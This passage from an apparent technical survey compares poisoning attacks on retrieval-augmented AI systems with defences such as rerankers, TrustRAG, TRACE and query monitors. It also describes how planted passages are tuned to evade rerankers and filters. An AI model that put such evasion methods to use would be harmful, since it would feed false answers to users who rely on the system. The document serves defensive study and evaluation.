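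| The same, but hidden after one second if still unchecked | 7 |
| Searchable only after the check | 0 |

Under the last policy, honest documents took 6.3 seconds to become searchable, compared with about 3 milliseconds when the system showed them before checking them. In one set of runs with the one-second limit, every honest document added during the backlog disappeared before the check reached it, typically for about five seconds.

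These counts assume a checker that makes no mistakes. Even so, a six-second delay hardly matters for a company's manuals, so checking first seems better for most collections. The choice is harder for live news and for any collection where a person must approve each document.

### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

Studies of single defences are hard to compare because they use different models and questions. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions, with the retriever Contriever and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A language model judged whether each answer matched the one the attacker wanted. The table shows the attack success rate on Natural Questions for three of the attacks, including CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as out of date.

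| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% |
| Rewording the user's question | 62% | 93% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 94% | 89% |
| Filter for long embeddings | 61% | 94% | 89% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% |

The two filters that examine passages one at a time did almost nothing to stop these attacks. This is unsurprising for the length filter, because the benchmark ranked passages by cosine similarity, so attackers gained nothing from long embeddings. The four defences in the lower rows, which change how the language model uses the passages, all reduced the attacks.

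TrustRAG, which clusters similar passages and then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge, held all 13 attacks to a success rate of 6% or less. It did much worse in other tests, including Li and colleagues' test, where three differently worded lies succeeded 27% of the time. The language model probably explains part of the gap. GPT-4o-mini may be able to answer many of the questions in Natural Questions without any passages, and a smaller model has less knowledge to compare the passages with.

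Adding passages with correct answers also made the attacks much less successful. In the original corpus, the top five results for most questions contained only one such passage. Zhang and colleagues built a medium and a large version of the corpus with more of them. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% in the original corpus to 11% in the medium one and 3% in the large one, and CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and 20%. However, Zhang and colleagues knew which questions the attacks targeted, while an operator would have to guess or add text on every subject that matters.

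### Rerankers

Many systems already use a reranker to improve their results. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers only on honest data and tested them as a defence. The retriever found 100 candidates and the reranker chose five. Before reranking, the researchers added the user's question to every candidate, which removes the advantage a passage gains by copying the question.

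The table gives results for Natural Questions with a Llama 3 model and five planted passages per question. An attack succeeded if the attacker's answer appeared in the first sentence of the model's output.

| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| CorruptRAG, basic version | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| Fluent passage written for rerankers | 91.8% | 63.0% |
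| The same, with altered characters | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The reranker also raised accuracy on unattacked questions from 33.4% to 37.4%. Most defences lower it, so an operator has good reason to use a reranker even if attacks are very rare.

The last two rows show attacks that Yang and colleagues designed to get past the reranker. They told a language model to open with the false answer, write like an encyclopedia, add supporting detail and stay on the subject. This needs no access to the reranker, but an attacker who has access can also change about five characters per passage to raise its score. A single planted passage of this kind still succeeded 58.6% of the time. A reranker therefore stops text that is badly written or irrelevant, much as Nie and colleagues found, but ranks false text highly when it answers the question directly.

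### Checks during generation

TrustRAG and RobustRAG both run the language model several times per question. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, an answer took about 2 seconds without a defence, 10 with TrustRAG and 15 with RobustRAG. The attack with altered characters still succeeded 48.0% of the time against TrustRAG and 69.2% against RobustRAG.

TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, is faster. It looks for a word that several retrieved passages are all pushing the model towards. For each token in a passage, it calculates

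influence = |∇ log P("Yes, the answer is:" | passage)|

The gradient ∇ measures how much a small change to the token's embedding would change the probability that the model continues with "Yes, the answer is:". TRACE then works in two steps, here with its balanced settings:

1. It takes the five most influential tokens from each of five passages, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It keeps any phrase that turns up in at least four passages.
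2. For each phrase it kept, it finds the three tokens in each passage that most influence the probability of that phrase. If a token recurs in at least three passages, TRACE raises an alarm.

If four passages claim that Elton John wrote "Bohemian Rhapsody", his name should pass both steps. The operator then also learns from the alarm which answer the attacker wanted.

With these settings, TRACE caught 88.1% of PoisonedRAG attacks and flagged 13.2% of unattacked questions. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it catches. Chen and colleagues point out this base-rate problem and recommend TRACE only as a first screen, with a further check on everything it flags.

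Honest passages that agree with each other can also trigger false alarms. TRACE raised an alarm in 39.2% of tests on 17 sets of retrieved passages, each with at least three passages supporting the correct answer. In most of these false alarms, the word TRACE flagged came from the correct answer. Questions with well-documented answers, which are the hardest to poison, are therefore the most likely to trigger false alarms.

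The method took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per question on two models and about 9 seconds on a third. It needs gradients, so the operator must have the model's parameters, not just access through a company's interface. It also misses a lone poisoned passage because it relies on repetition across passages.

### Retrieval across many questions

The checks above consider one query at a time. Pathak and Sharma's monitor compares searches by many users, looking for new passages that almost no query except the target retrieves. In the test where it caught every attack, it also raised no alarm on 714 unattacked queries that had retrieved legitimate new documents.

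The monitor reviews recent searches periodically, so it delays neither uploads nor answers. But the operator has to store users' queries and each passage's arrival date. Pathak and Sharma advise combining the monitor with a hub check that runs when a passage enters the corpus. The hub check stops passages that match many queries, and the monitor catches groups of passages aimed at a single query. Neither is much use against a passage that gives a false answer to a popular question.

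### Do weak signals add up?

Ntoulas and colleagues combined weak signals in a decision tree, which detected almost three times as much web spam as their best single feature.

Simple rules for combining detectors trade missed passages against false alarms. Suppose an operator has three detectors, each with the 2006 error rates, and their mistakes are independent. If one alarm is enough to reject a passage, only 0.3% of poisoned passages get through, but a corpus of 8 million produces about 318,000 false alarms. If all three must agree, there are only about 19 false alarms and the detectors catch 6.4 of the ten poisoned passages on average, which would be an excellent result for such a rare attack.

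*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAGuard, which retrieves more passages than the model needs and then filters them. It splits each passage in two and rejects it if the halves differ greatly in perplexity, if either half has a very high perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. Scoring the halves separately should help against a strange trigger in front of normal prose, because an average over the whole passage can hide the trigger.

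Cheng and colleagues multiply the three filters' miss rates to get an upper limit on the share of poisoned passages that survive. If each filter misses 40%, that limit is 6.4%. But two of the filters use the same pair of perplexity scores, so a fluent passage is likely to pass both. If all three filters miss the same 40% of poisoned passages, then 40% survive.

As the paper describes it, the third filter takes its similarity cut-off from a random sample of the corpus. Retrieved passages are much closer to the question than average ones, so the nearest among 2.7 million would nearly all exceed that cut-off, poisoned or not. Operators need to set cut-offs using the kind of text that reaches the check.

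An attacker can also tune a passage against several filters at once. Qian's perplexity filter caught 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's passages and the GPT-4 filter caught 14.2%, so together they could have caught at most 22.9%. A third filter that judges the wording would probably help little.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) uses a broader mix of five signals: phrases that instruct the model, unusual capitalization or repetition, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and distance from the other embeddings. Its overall score is an average of the documents' scores, with more weight given to those most similar to the question. This average can hide a single poisoned passage. If one of ten equally similar passages has a poisoning probability of 0.9 and the others have 0.1, the overall score is only 0.18.

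All five signals come from text that the attacker may have written. The attacker has less direct control over signals such as the account that uploaded a file, other users' queries, and information from the language model's training, so these should fail together less often. No published test has combined those three.

#### Too few real cases

The web spam classifiers learned from thousands of pages made by real spammers, while poisoning detectors learn from attacks that researchers generate, often with a single method, and can learn to recognise that method. Xu and colleagues tuned a detector that adds two signals, the similarity between a passage's two halves and the passage's distance from its nearest neighbours. It caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages made with the method used for tuning, but only 4 of 64 made with a different method. It also rejected 65 of 320 legitimate passages.

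Published incidents like the hot-dog ranking and the false airline numbers are too few and too varied to train a classifier. They are also a biased sample because they exclude attacks that nobody noticed. Small tests leave much uncertainty even about laboratory attacks. Cisco's scanner found nine of ten planted hubs in each image collection, so the true detection rate for each could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.
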